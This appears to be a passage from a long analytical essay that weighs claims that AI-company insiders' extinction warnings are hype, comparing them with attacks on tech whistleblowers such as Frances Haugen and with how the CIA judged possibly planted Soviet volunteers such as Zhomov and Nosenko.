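Alexander considers the corporate-plot stories "clearly false" for three reasons: experts outside the big companies are just as worried, the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb". He has ties to the people under suspicion, having helped Kokotajlo write the forecast *AI 2027*.

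His best evidence about outsiders is a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% thought safety research should have higher priority. Few of them could expect to profit from promoting Anthropic or OpenAI, so the survey seriously weakens the claim that the companies invented the danger to sell their products.

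However, it does not show that outsiders are as worried as company employees, because Alexander gives no separate figure for the employees. As with the 2022 survey, the question also covered outcomes short of extinction and, as he quotes it, set no deadline, so the answers are a milder warning than Hubinger's 10%. Researchers who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer. And the companies' publicity could have influenced academics, though they are better placed than most people to see through it.

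Some of Alexander's examples are stronger than others. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, built his career at a university. Geoffrey Hinton shared the award but is a poor example of someone unaffiliated with a major AI company, since he worked at Google for a decade before he quit. The third winner, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and is not worried, so a financial stake in AI doesn't always lead someone to issue warnings. Alexander also lists former employees who are alarmed, such as Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021. But former employees who aren't alarmed seldom make the news, so the list can't show how common alarm is among former employees.

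Alexander is more convincing about the leaders' early views. He links to a 62-page debate on AI safety strategy from October 2013 between Amodei, who did not then work in technology, and others including Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. On a podcast in 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei worried about an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped to make them cooperate. That year he also hired Page Hedley as an adviser, who suggested to executives that OpenAI could build a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley later told The New Yorker that Brockman kept asking how OpenAI would raise money and win.

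Amodei's 2026 plan for companies and then governments to agree on limits resembles one that his adviser proposed nine years earlier, before Anthropic existed, so he probably didn't invent it to help sell shares. Altman has a similar defence, because he wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI's founding, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. But either man could sincerely want regulation and still prefer the kind that burdens his own company least.

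The argument that a plot would be stupid is the weakest of the three. Executives sometimes do stupid things, and a plan that failed in September may have looked clever in August. The argument works best against the claim that companies plotted to frighten the whole country into supporting rules that, as Trump pointed out, could bankrupt them. It works less well against the claim that a company believes in the danger and describes it in a way that also makes its products look impressive, since doing that has little downside and might help the company.

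### Employees who attack the company

People who have worked at a company don't necessarily share its motive for hype. To attribute that motive to a former employee, a critic needs to point to some connection, such as shares in the company, instructions from it, or a way of thinking the employee picked up at work.

Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares but told Axios that he still had equity in OpenAI, so he could profit if OpenAI became more valuable. But attacking OpenAI in public and suggesting a temporary ban on better models would be unlikely to raise its value.

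The evidence that Anthropic instructed him is very thin. The Daily Wire infers from his short stay that he joined intending to quit. It also reports that a writer found his photograph on the website of a British group, Newspeak, and on this basis calls him a political operative. The photograph might show that he knew the group, but it doesn't connect his resignation to Anthropic. The article treats his colleagues' support as a sign of a plot, though people who shared his fears would have supported him anyway.

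Lambert thinks Coxon's workplace affected his judgement. He says that people at the leading companies, especially Anthropic, "operate with a religious energy" and lose touch with how others see AI. He adds that many of them predicted AI's progress better than he did, but that this doesn't make them right about what comes next. An employee could keep these habits of thought after leaving, which would be a reason to discount his forecast but not to call him a marketer.

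### How the charges conflict

Critics dismiss some warnings as cynical marketing, which implies that the speaker doesn't believe them, and others as fanaticism, which implies that the speaker does. Sacks has accused Anthropic of a calculated strategy of fear-mongering and has also blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose members presumably mean what they say. Both charges could be true of different people, as in Andreessen's story of the Baptists and the bootleggers, but they can't both be true of the same person's statement. Someone who is 70% sure that Amodei doesn't believe his own warning can be at most 30% sure that he is a sincere fanatic.

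Evidence against one charge should make the speaker more credible. Suppose a critic thinks it 40% likely that Amodei is a cynic, 40% likely that he is a fanatic, and 20% likely that he is a sincere and sound judge. The critic then reads a 2013 debate in which Amodei took part and decides that he can't be a cynic. If a fanatic and a sound judge were equally likely to have taken part, the critic should now think it 67% likely that Amodei is a fanatic and 33% likely that he is a sound judge. A critic who instead moves the whole 40% to the fanatic still thinks it only 20% likely that Amodei is a sound judge, so disproving the first charge hasn't made him any more credible to that critic.

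The conflict disappears if the critic drops the claim of dishonesty, because a company can profit from fears that its staff sincerely hold. The Wall Street Journal reported that Coxon had left OpenAI for Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. Employees who worry in public contributed a good deal to that reputation, and so helped Anthropic recruit an experienced researcher from its main competitor. He resigned a few months later because he thought Anthropic was not being careful enough.

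## The same charges against Frances Haugen and other technology whistleblowers

Technology companies and their defenders made most of these charges years before Coxon resigned. The earlier disputes were largely about things that had already happened, such as what a company did with its users' data, and several have since reached regulators and juries. Readers can therefore compare what critics said about a whistleblower's motives with what later turned out to be true. Famous cases are not a random sample, though, because people hear mostly about whistleblowers who made striking claims and found powerful allies.

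### What Haugen took and what she claimed

Frances Haugen joined Facebook as a product manager in 2019 and left in May 2021 with thousands of pages of internal documents and research, according to Fortune (2021). She gave them to The Wall Street Journal and later to other news organisations. The Journal began publishing articles based partly on them that September. She also filed at least eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to PolitiFact. She revealed her name in early October and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later.

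The Journal reported that Facebook's algorithm encouraged discord and that the company's own researchers had concluded that its app Instagram could damage teenagers' mental health. Haugen went further in her written *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), telling the senators that Facebook had consistently put profit ahead of safety and that her documents proved it had misled the public about its own research. Anyone with the documents could check what Facebook's researchers had written, but her claim that the company consistently chose profit was a judgement about hundreds of decisions, most of which she had not seen.

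### Attacks on her motives

That December, the Journal described the company's response in an article that Fox Business' *Facebook's pushback* reproduces. The day after Haugen went public, Facebook's Washington staff began telling lawmakers and advocacy groups on the right that she was trying to help Democrats. Later they warned Democratic staff members that Republicans were focused on Facebook's ban on posts supporting Kyle Rittenhouse, a teenager who killed two people during unrest in Wisconsin and was acquitted. Republicans and Democrats who knew about the conversations said the aim was to keep the parties from uniting behind tougher rules.

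These sources were anonymous, and the Journal had a stake in defending the documents. One conservative campaigner, David Bozell, confirmed that the company had contacted him but said they did not discuss Haugen. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Facebook Scandal That Wasn't* responded by questioning the newspaper's motives, accusing its owner, Rupert Murdoch, of "pursuing vendettas".

The evidence for Haugen's partisanship was that she had given Democratic politicians just under $2,000 over five years and was working with a public relations firm run by former Obama aides. She probably preferred Democrats, and that preference might have affected which documents she copied. But Facebook's researchers had written the documents, and nobody suggested that those researchers were working for the Democrats. Mike Lee, a Republican senator from Utah, said that "the documents speak for themselves".

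Facebook representatives also told reporters that she was a proxy for Pierre Omidyar, the billionaire founder of eBay, who funds groups critical of large technology firms. The Hill's *Ebay founder funding Facebook whistleblower* cites a Politico report that Omidyar's organisation Luminate handled her press and government relations in Europe, and that he had given $150,000 the previous year to Whistleblower Aid, which provided her lawyers. The Week's *The founder of eBay is reportedly helping Frances Haugen take on Facebook* notes that her main American publicist also worked for a group he funded. Haugen said she had accepted limited help from nonprofits linked to Omidyar but no money.

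PolitiFact found no evidence that Haugen was a plant. The journalist Glenn Greenwald argued in *Pierre Omidyar's Financing of the Facebook "Whistleblower" Campaign Reveals a Great Deal* that her backers wanted to control online speech. A reader could share his fear of censorship and still believe all the figures in the slides she leaked.

Marc Andreessen sat on Facebook's board during this dispute, and the Journal named him and Peter Thiel as the directors who encouraged chief executive Mark Zuckerberg to push back. Less than two years later, Andreessen published his essay on the "Baptists" of the AI panic.

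### Attacks on her competence

In public, Facebook mostly questioned what Haugen was in a position to know. Its spokeswoman Lena Pietsch said that Haugen had worked there for less than two years, managed nobody, and never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives. She added that Haugen had said more than six times in her testimony that she did not work on the subject in question.

Haugen had led product management for a team on civic misinformation and later worked on counter-espionage, so she had first-hand knowledge of how Facebook handled misinformation but not of its research on teenagers. Listeners therefore had good reason to give less weight to her opinions about Instagram. But the criticism that she lacked first-hand knowledge had little bearing on the slides about Instagram, because they were other people's work and she needed no expertise to copy them accurately.

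Vice quotes a reply from Samidh Chakrabarti, who founded Facebook's civic integrity team. He pointed out that he had worked there for more than six years, managed many people and led meetings with top executives, and he considered Haugen's views on regulation and research "entirely valid for debate". He did not go as far as saying she was right, but his reply suggests that her opinions did not come from her short tenure.

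Senior people at the company later faced the same criticism. Law360's *Insider Critiques Of Meta Came From Ignorance, Jury Told* reports that a vice president of Meta, which was called Facebook until late 2021, testified at a trial in September 2026 that criticisms of the company's data handling came from a lack of understanding. The critics were Sheryl Sandberg, its former chief operating officer, and Gibson Dunn, a law firm that had helped it investigate. The vice president may have known more about the details than they did, but Sandberg had attended plenty of meetings with top executives.

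### The dispute over the slides

Facebook's head of research also argued that the Journal had misread the research, an argument that did not depend on who Haugen was (Raychoudhury, 2021, *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*). According to the best-known slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls, but this figure covered only girls who already said they had such issues. Of these, 22% said Instagram made them feel better and 45.5% said it made no difference, which leaves about a third who felt worse. On the other 11 problems in the survey, including anxiety and loneliness, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

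Some of the disagreement came from taking percentages of different groups. The Journal reported that among teenagers with suicidal thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of Americans traced them to Instagram. Raychoudhury replied that this was about 1% of all the teenagers surveyed. Both figures can be correct. The survey covered 2,605 teenagers, so 1% would be about 26 of them. How alarming readers find that will depend partly on how many millions of teenagers use Instagram.

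Facebook gave Congress the two main sets of slides and then published them with notes. In the notes, it warned that the survey did not use a random sample and that its methods were "not appropriate for studying causality". Some findings came from focus groups of only 40 teenagers, whom the researchers had chosen because they were struggling. These problems seriously limit what Haugen could prove with the slides, but they apply equally to Raychoudhury's statement that the research showed Instagram helping many teenagers, because a girl can be wrong about what makes her feel better as well as worse.

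Courts have since considered much more evidence. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta's platforms harmed children's mental health and that the company had broken state consumer protection law (Lee, *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*, 2026). The New Mexico Department of Justice, which brought the case, says Meta must pay $942 million in total. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) covers a second verdict that month, in Los Angeles, which Meta has appealed. In August, Meta agreed to pay over $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states and several territories, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Weiser announces historic settlement with Meta Platforms* (2026). The states had accused Meta of knowingly exposing young users to serious mental harm and misleading the public about safety. The settlement,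 which needed a court's approval, did not establish that the accusations were true.

These results support Haugen's claims about children's safety, but lawyers used far more than her documents to obtain them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the New Mexico jurors studied a large body of internal correspondence and heard from executives, engineers, psychiatric experts and other former employees. Arturo Béjar, who once led safety engineering at Facebook, had the direct experience that Haugen lacked. In *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*, Ruwitch (2026) reports that he told the court in the states' case that the company's culture put user numbers ahead of child safety. Haugen's claim that Facebook's algorithm led to violence in several countries has had no comparable test.

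### Wylie and Cambridge Analytica

In March 2018, Christopher Wylie, a Canadian data consultant, told The Observer and The New York Times that his former employer, the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica, had used data from tens of millions of Facebook profiles without their owners' consent. The firm replied that he was a contractor who had left in 2014, had no direct knowledge of its work since then, and had tried to set up a rival business. Facebook suspended his account and said he had received some of the data himself.

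Wylie had brought emails, invoices, contracts and records of bank transfers, and his story about the data held up. Facebook soon estimated that Cambridge Analytica might have obtained data from 87 million profiles. In 2019 Facebook was facing a $5 billion penalty from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and paid another $100 million to settle SEC charges, as Kint (2026) recounts in *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement*. The title refers to the part of the August 2026 settlement that covers Cambridge Analytica.

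New Mexico refused to join that settlement and went to trial. In September, jurors found that Meta had wilfully lied 26 times, about subjects including privacy, misinformation and its investigation of outside app developers, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. A former employee had testified that executives' anger over the cost weakened that investigation, according to Law360's *Post-Cambridge Analytica Investigation Unserious, Jury Told*. In October the judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) says the company was expected to appeal and its lawyers argued that the jury had not found harm to anyone in the state.

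Wylie's claims about what Cambridge Analytica could do with the data were less well supported. He said he had helped build a psychological warfare tool for Steve Bannon, then one of the firm's executives, which left him open to the charge of hyping his own work. Britain's data protection regulator reported in 2020 that the firm had mostly used familiar methods and widely available software, and that some of its own staff doubted how well these worked. The regulator also found that the firm had not worked on the Brexit referendum beyond some early enquiries. A critic who suspected Wylie of exaggerating the tool would have had a point, but would have been wrong to doubt him about the data.

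### Zhang, Zatko, Wynn-Williams and Baig

Sophie Zhang, a data scientist, looked for fake activity on Facebook until the company dismissed her in 2020 for poor performance. In a farewell memo to colleagues, which BuzzFeed News obtained, she wrote that governments were using fake accounts and pages to mislead their citizens and that Facebook was slow to stop them. In 2021 she went public in The Guardian with internal documents. She admitted neglecting her assigned work to pursue these cases, so the company may have been right about her performance, but it suffered because of her concern about the fake activity.

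Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice president, replied that Zhang was describing fake likes and that these were not among the most urgent threats. But Facebook had removed a network that it linked to people running social media for the Honduran government. In October 2020, more than a year after Zhang reported a similar operation in Azerbaijan, it removed thousands of pages that it linked to the ruling party's youth wing. Her reports of fake activity were therefore right. It is harder to determine how much harm the activity did and whether Facebook should have put it ahead of other threats, and no court has settled either question.

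Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker who goes by Mudge, was Twitter's head of security until it fired him in January 2022. That summer he told the SEC, the FTC and the Department of Justice that too many employees had access to sensitive systems, that much of the company's software was out of date, and that Twitter had misled regulators about these problems. Twitter said it had fired him for poor performance and ineffective leadership, and it called his timing opportunistic because Elon Musk was then trying to get out of buying the company.

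Zatko's complaint included internal documents, among them an outside assessment of Twitter's work against misinformation. Musk added the allegations to his court case, but he completed the purchase in October 2022, so they never came to trial. The Washington Post reported a few months later that another former engineer had told Congress and the FTC that staff could still post from any user's account. This supports Zatko's claim about access, though it too is an allegation. His claims about automated accounts helped Musk less than the headlines suggested, because he did not show that Twitter's published estimate of their number was too low.

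Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, published the memoir *Careless People* in 2025. Meta said in a short statement that it had fired her eight years earlier for poor performance and "toxic behavior", that anti-Facebook activists had since paid her, and that she was trying to sell books. An arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the memoir because of a non-disparagement clause in her severance agreement, but did not decide whether the book was true.

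Her best-supported claim is that Facebook developed censorship tools in the hope of entering China. She had given the SEC internal documents about this, and The New York Times had reported on such a tool in 2016. Meta acknowledges that it once explored operating in China but denies her wider account of how closely it worked with Beijing. She also accused a senior executive of sexual harassment. Meta says an investigation at the time found her allegations misleading and unfounded, and outsiders have little evidence beyond the two accounts.

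Attaullah Baig managed security work at WhatsApp, which Meta owns, until the company dismissed him in February 2025. He sued that September, alleging that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data and that Meta had retaliated when he complained. Meta called this a "familiar playbook" in which someone dismissed for poor performance goes public with distorted claims. The Labor Department had already rejected his retaliation complaint. That decision counts against his account of why he lost his job, but it does not establish who could see users' data. No court had ruled on the data access claim by the end of 2025.

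### Which claims held up

Meta and Twitter said Zhang, Zatko, Wynn-Williams and Baig had performed badly. Haugen's critics called her a partisan, and Wylie's former employer called him a competitor. Because all six faced some attack of this kind, the attacks gave outsiders almost no help in deciding which whistleblowers to believe.

Motive was also a poor guide to which of one person's claims were accurate. Christopher Wylie was right about Cambridge Analytica's data but seems to have overstated its powers of persuasion, and he had the same history with the company when he made both claims. Someone who discounted everything he said by the same amount would have believed too little about the data and possibly too much about the persuasion.

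The attacks on motive were useful in one way, because they gave people a reason to look hard at what these whistleblowers inferred. When the whistleblowers went beyond their evidence, they usually made the company look more harmful or its technology more powerful, as one would expect from people who had come to oppose it. The companies had the opposite bias, and anyone who checked only the whistleblowers would have missed the 26 lies that the New Mexico jury found.

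The type of claim was a better guide to whether it would hold up than the whistleblower's motive. Claims about what a company had recorded or done, such as who received the data or which pages were fake, mostly held up when someone could check them. Claims about what caused a harm or what executives cared about were much harder to settle. Several unresolved accusations, including Baig's, concern facts that Meta could confirm or refute from its own records.

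Documents made the whistleblowers' motives matter less, mainly because they gave the companies something else to answer. Once Facebook had published the Instagram slides, statisticians could debate the sample without considering Haugen's politics. For the same reason, Wynn-Williams's claims about China are easier to assess than her account of private encounters. Selective disclosure was still a problem, though, and some of the most revealing documents in the Cambridge Analytica disputes came from lawsuits rather than leaks. Kint describes an internal report, which Meta had fought to keep sealed, showing that developers linked to countries including China, Russia and North Korea had access to user data.

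Coxon published no documents. The Instagram slides proved what girls had told Facebook's researchers, and internal messages could likewise have proved that Coxon's colleagues feared extinction, but not that their fear was justified.

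## How intelligence services judge volunteers who may be planted

Haugen's documents were useful partly because nobody thought Facebook had written them to mislead The Wall Street Journal. An intelligence service has to consider that a volunteer's documents may be meant to mislead it. A Soviet officer who gave the CIA genuine secrets might have turned against his government, or his government might have chosen the secrets and sent him. In the 1960s the CIA imprisoned a man who was very probably a genuine defector, and in the late 1980s it worked for three years with a false volunteer.

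### The best sources and the most suspect

A walk-in is a person who offers secrets to a foreign intelligence service that has not recruited him. *The Monster Plot* (1976), an internal CIA report on one defector's case by a small team of agency veterans, found that between 1949 and 1970 the agency had several sources inside Soviet bloc governments who reported on military plans and capabilities. Almost all of them had volunteered. The agency liked to say that it had "recruited" them, but the team thought it more accurate to say that the Soviets had recruited the Americans.

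Western officials made it especially difficult for Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, to offer his services. He wrote to both the Queen and President Eisenhower before British and American intelligence would work with him. While Penkovsky was supplying intelligence, James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence, told people outside the agency that he was a Soviet provocation. The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, arrested Penkovsky in 1962. The intelligence he had supplied still had strategic value in 1976.

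Angleton was wrong about Penkovsky, but intelligence services do send their opponents false volunteers, known as dangles. A recruited dangle can learn how the opponent contacts its agents and what it most wants to know, feed it false information, and waste its officers' time. Real and false volunteers look much the same at first, since both arrive uninvited with something valuable and a story about why they came. Officers therefore look for bona fides, evidence that a volunteer is who he says he is and that nobody else controls him. They also have to watch for fabricators, who invent information for their own ends.

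### What the sender has to give away

A dangle, or planted volunteer, has to bring some information that is both true and new, or the service he approaches will drop him. The service that sends him must therefore give up real information, and usually has to give up more to make him more convincing. The receiving service can use this to judge a volunteer by the damage he does, since one who seriously harms the KGB is probably not working for it.

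The KGB sent many dangles, or planted volunteers, but was reluctant to risk important secrets or the people who knew them. *Beautiful in Another Context*, a 2025 article by former US government contractor Alexander Orleans in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, gives two reasons. KGB officers feared that a superior might later decide that a document they had released was too sensitive. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for the KGB, said after his arrest that Soviet officials expected to be "called before some Stalinlike tribunal and be shot for treason". KGB officers also feared that a dangle who knew real secrets might actually defect. Losing a staff officer would be very damaging because he knew how the organisation worked from the inside. So the KGB usually sent people who claimed only occasional access to anything important.

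In 1971 the CIA officer Burton Gerber studied the volunteers whom Angleton had condemned as plants and concluded that most of them had probably been genuine. He also found no case in which the KGB had sent a staff officer to pose as a volunteer. Over the following years the CIA's Soviet division came to treat this second finding as a rule of thumb, and FBI agents independently reached the same view. Orleans found nothing to suggest that Gerber presented the rule as a guarantee.

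### Aleksandr Zhomov

In June 1985 Ames, who then worked on counterintelligence in that division, sold the KGB the names of more than a dozen Soviet officials secretly working for the United States. The KGB arrested so many of them over the next 18 months that the CIA was bound to look for a traitor. To protect Ames, the KGB needed to give the CIA another explanation for the arrests.

The KGB prepared two explanations. One was that it had penetrated the CIA's Moscow station by technical means. The other was that its internal counterintelligence directorate had become brilliant at following American officers, who had grown careless. Aleksandr Zhomov's job was to deliver the second. He was 32, had been in the KGB for ten years, spoke nearly perfect English, and supervised the teams that followed CIA officers around Moscow. His superior reportedly told him in December 1986 to come up with a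 plan within a month.

In May 1987 Zhomov approached Jack Downing, the CIA's station chief, on the night train from Moscow to Leningrad. He gave Downing surveillance photographs of Downing and his wife, and a long note in which he described his job without giving his name. He wrote that he was fed up with the Soviet system, his marriage was failing, and he wanted to go to America. He also set out how they would communicate. On Friday nights Downing was to leave his car unlocked outside one of several restaurants and cinemas. Zhomov would get in, supposedly to search Downing's briefcase for the KGB, and leave documents there.

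This arrangement suited Zhomov's cover and kept the CIA from ever questioning him at length. A volunteer who immediately offered to spy and brought a complete communications plan would have looked like an obvious dangle to the KGB's own foreign intelligence officers. The CIA gave him the codename GTPROLOGUE and accepted his terms.

In his next delivery, Zhomov warned that the KGB was about to send a series of false volunteers to the Moscow station. They began to arrive in July, just as he had described them. His information was accurate, but only because the KGB had made it so. He also supplied a correct list of the agents whom the CIA had lost in 1985 and 1986, and attributed every loss to good Soviet surveillance and bad American tradecraft. The KGB gave away very little by revealing what had happened to these agents, because the CIA could no longer save them.

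Gerber, who now ran the Soviet division, and his deputy Paul Redmond were suspicious from the start but decided to work with Zhomov. If he was genuine, he would be a superb source, and if he wasn't, his reports would show what the KGB wanted them to believe. This can be sensible even when a volunteer is probably false. Suppose a genuine source is worth V, running a false one does harm L, and the chance that the volunteer is genuine is p. Working with him is worthwhile if pV is greater than (1 − p)L, which means p must be greater than L/(V + L). If V is nine times L, a chance of just over 10% is enough.

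But L was larger than it had seemed. The CIA's Moscow station pretended to believe the false volunteers Zhomov had warned about, to avoid exposing him, and handling them took up most of its time. Zhomov's reports also helped lead the CIA to discard information from Sergey Fedorenko, a genuine Soviet volunteer.

Meanwhile the warning signs accumulated. After the first deliveries, Zhomov gave the CIA nothing that would hurt the KGB. Some managers resisted asking him hard questions for fear of angering him, and he gave vague answers to the ones he did get. He said he was saving his best secrets until he reached America, but he never asked when he could leave. A clumsy KGB mistake exposed two of the other dangles beyond doubt. The station seems to have blamed the usual Soviet incompetence, without noticing that this conflicted with Zhomov's story of Soviet brilliance.

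In November 1989 another KGB officer, Sergey Papushin, defected and recognised Zhomov's photograph. He said Zhomov was happily married and doted on his daughter. By April 1990, the five people at headquarters who knew about the case were taking a straw poll after each message. A majority thought Zhomov was genuine in only about half the polls.

The CIA finally tested Zhomov by taking him at his word and giving him an altered American passport and a plan to leave for Estonia on 10 July 1990, then go on to Helsinki by ferry. He never arrived. On 14 July, a man on the Leningrad train slipped the new station chief's wife an angry note complaining that the passport was too dangerous to use. When the couple got off the train, Zhomov was openly part of the team following them.

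Orleans found no evidence that Zhomov convinced the CIA there was no traitor. He thinks the KGB may only have wanted to gain time. CIA investigators did not start investigating Ames until late 1989, and he remained free until 1994.

### A test the KGB knew about

Ames had told the KGB which of its earlier dangles the CIA had seen through, and later advised it on how to send better ones. Orleans thinks Ames probably also told the KGB that the CIA did not expect it to use staff officers as dangles, though this is not proven. Edward Lee Howard, a former CIA officer who had defected to Moscow, could have given similar advice.

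An invented example shows how such advice can stop working once the KGB learns of it. Suppose that half of all volunteers are dangles, that 20% of genuine volunteers are KGB staff officers, and that only 1% of dangles are. A volunteer who proves to be a staff officer is then 95% likely to be genuine. If the KGB learns of the test and makes 20% of its dangles staff officers too, that likelihood falls to 50%, the same as for any other volunteer. If it uses staff officers for 40% of its dangles, the likelihood falls to 33%, and passing the test is a reason for suspicion. An intelligence officer who relied on past cases would still put it at 95%.

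The CIA could have looked beyond Zhomov's rank and asked how much his information had harmed the KGB. Staging the other dangles had taken the KGB some effort, but the information had otherwise done it little harm. An intelligence service can fake a credential far more easily than it can fake real damage to itself. It can still accept real damage if the stakes are high enough, so this test isn't safe either.

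Cuba was deceiving the CIA on a larger scale. In June 1987, weeks after Zhomov's first approach, the Cuban intelligence officer Florentino Aspillaga defected and revealed that nearly all the Cubans the CIA thought it had recruited were working for Havana. Aspillaga was himself a volunteer, so if the CIA had turned away all volunteers for fear of dangles, it would have gone on trusting its false agents.

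Officers who handle agents also have motives. Redmond, who later became the CIA's head of counterintelligence, recalled that colleagues refused to believe their sources might be false, "particularly when promotions were involved". Orleans calls the wish for a spectacular success "the hunger". It leads a service to trust sources too easily, although some CIA officers in the 1960s had built their reputations on suspicion.

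### Yuri Nosenko

Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer, defected to the CIA in December 1961. He said the KGB had an agent high up in American intelligence and would send false defectors to discredit him and protect that agent. Early in 1962 the CIA received a diagnosis that he had a paranoid personality. According to the CIA report, his handlers treated this as something that could disrupt his interviews, not as a reason to doubt his theories.

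Those theories appealed to Angleton, and recent history made them plausible. The KGB had agents at senior levels of British and West German intelligence, and it had caught Pyotr Popov, the CIA's first important source in Soviet military intelligence. *A Fixation on Moles* (Royden, 2011) describes how Angleton became convinced that the KGB had penetrated the CIA too and was using what it learned to send false agents.

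In June 1962 Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer visiting Geneva with a Soviet delegation, approached the Americans. He said a woman had stolen 900 Swiss francs of official money from him, and offered two secrets for 2,000 francs. Both secrets later turned out to be true. Tennent Bagley, one of the two CIA officers who met him, joined in reporting to headquarters by cable that Nosenko had "conclusively proved" his bona fides.

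Bagley then flew to Washington, where Angleton gave him 10 to 15 volumes of interviews, evidently Golitsyn's, to read over a weekend. He came away convinced that Nosenko was a plant. They wanted Golitsyn's opinion, so Bagley put some of Nosenko's information into a fake anonymous letter and showed it to him. But he first told Golitsyn, whose theory he was testing, that he suspected a deception, which made the question a leading one. Golitsyn agreed that there were serious signs of deception. When he heard that the source had said nothing to discredit him, he suggested that the KGB might be planning a kidnapping or trying to divert attention from his leads.

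Nosenko returned to Geneva in January 1964 and defected. He now said that he had handled the KGB's file on Lee Harvey Oswald, who had shot President Kennedy two months earlier, and that the KGB had never dealt with Oswald. This seemed too convenient to be true. In April the CIA locked him up for more than three years, much of that time in a specially built unit at Camp Peary in Virginia. *Nosenko* (Heuer, 1987) reports that interrogators used psychological intimidation and physical hardship, and manipulated a lie detector test to pressure him. They were trying to prove his guilt, so they largely ignored what he could tell them about the KGB.

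In 1967 Bagley's division produced a report of more than 800 pages on the problems in Nosenko's story. Richard Helms, the CIA's director, then gave the case to Bruce Solie of the agency's security office, who questioned Nosenko in a friendly way for nine months and concluded that he was genuine. The CIA later released Nosenko and, in 1969, hired him as a consultant. Helms gave both men medals, Bagley's for exposing Nosenko as a plant and Solie's, about four years later, for clearing him.

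### A theory that absorbs every confirmation

Critics inside the CIA called the theory behind Nosenko's imprisonment the Monster Plot. The 1976 report criticises a technique that Bagley called "mirror reading". Its writers found no definition of the term in thousands of pages by Bagley and his staff, but guessed that it had originally meant assuming the opposite of whatever a defector said.

In Erik Olsson's model of testimony, believing the opposite of what a source says is the right way to treat a systematic liar. But a planted volunteer can't lie systematically, because he has to tell the truth most of the time to be believed. An analyst who reverses everything volunteers say will reject the true information the KGB supplied to make its plants believable, along with everything a genuine defector has to offer.

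The treatment of two of Nosenko's friends shows how the theory worked. He suggested that the CIA try to recruit Vladimir Suslov, a United Nations official in New York, and Vasiliy Vakhrushev, a diplomat in Paris. Independent sources confirmed that both men might be open to an approach, which would normally have supported Nosenko. But in 1964 Bagley's division wrote that other reports about Suslov were "supporting our suspicion that he is being offered to us". According to the CIA report, this confirmation counted against the two men more than anything else.

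When Nosenko described a KGB operation the CIA already knew about, his accusers said the KGB was giving away nothing new, and when he described an unknown one, they said nobody could confirm it. Counting both against him breaks a basic rule of probability. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that Nosenko is a plant and a 50% chance that a given lead will check out. If a confirmed lead would raise his suspicion to 70%, a failed lead has to lower it to 30%, because the average of the two must equal his present belief. If he expects to become more suspicious whatever he finds, he should be more suspicious already, and he can't learn anything about whether Nosenko is a plant by investigating the lead.

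The theory also left the CIA with no sources it could treat as independent. Officers normally check one source against another, but if the KGB controls them all, their agreement only shows that it has coached them well. About a dozen sources fell under suspicion. So did several loyal CIA officers, some of whom had Slavic backgrounds, and the search for the traitor ruined careers. At various times, some of the searchers suspected the CIA's director. According to the report, nobody knows how many more Soviet agents and defectors the agency might have gained by treating volunteers better.

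### Heuer's five ways of judging a source

Richards Heuer, a CIA officer, believed in the Monster Plot when he first heard the arguments in 1965 and changed his mind as the evidence came in. According to *Remembering Richards J Heuer*, he feared in 1975 that his position in the Nosenko affair would stop him from rising further in operations, so he had a personal stake in the dispute. In his 1987 article he distinguished five methods that officers had used, mostly without realising it, to decide whether Nosenko was a plant.

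An analyst who judges by motive asks whether the opponent had a reason to deceive, and the means and opportunity to do it. Most of the charges against AI insiders also begin with motive. The KGB would have had a good reason to send Nosenko if it had an agent in the CIA to protect. But as Heuer points out, most people have a motive and an opportunity to cheat on their taxes, and many don't. Nosenko's conduct did not fit the supposed motive either. He never disparaged Golitsyn, and his fuller information allowed Western services to stop the KGB's operations in three of the most important cases that both men had reported.

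Analysts look for gaps and contradictions in a volunteer's story, and Nosenko's had many. He lied about his rank and gave three different dates for joining the KGB. A KGB team preparing a false defector would surely have had him memorize one date. He turned out to be the spoiled son of a Soviet minister, and was hiding that he had failed an exam in Marxism-Leninism and owed his career to his parents. The CIA created other contradictions by mistake. Nosenko had told his handlers about an American sergeant who repaired code machines. They translated the man's job as "mechanic" and took it to mean a garage mechanic, and when Nosenko corrected them in 1964 they accused him of changing his story.

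In 1968 and 1969 three officers went through the long list of anomalies again and found only 14 that any of them considered important. Two decided that Nosenko was genuine. The third, who had been a leading supporter of the Monster Plot, still thought Nosenko was a plant but was much less sure.

In a **litmus test**, an analyst compares a new source with one believed to be reliable. This works well if that belief is correct. The CIA used its mistaken certainty about Nosenko's guilt as the standard, so anyone who supported his story failed, and the mistake spread to other cases.

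An analyst adds up the harm the source has done to the other side. Nosenko gave leads to about 238 Americans and 200 other foreigners the KGB had taken an interest in. Golitsyn had reported only that the American embassy in Moscow was bugged, but Nosenko said which offices had microphones and where. The State Department tore out the walls and found 52 microphones, 47 of them still working. Solie relied mainly on this method to conclude, correctly, that Nosenko was a genuine defector.

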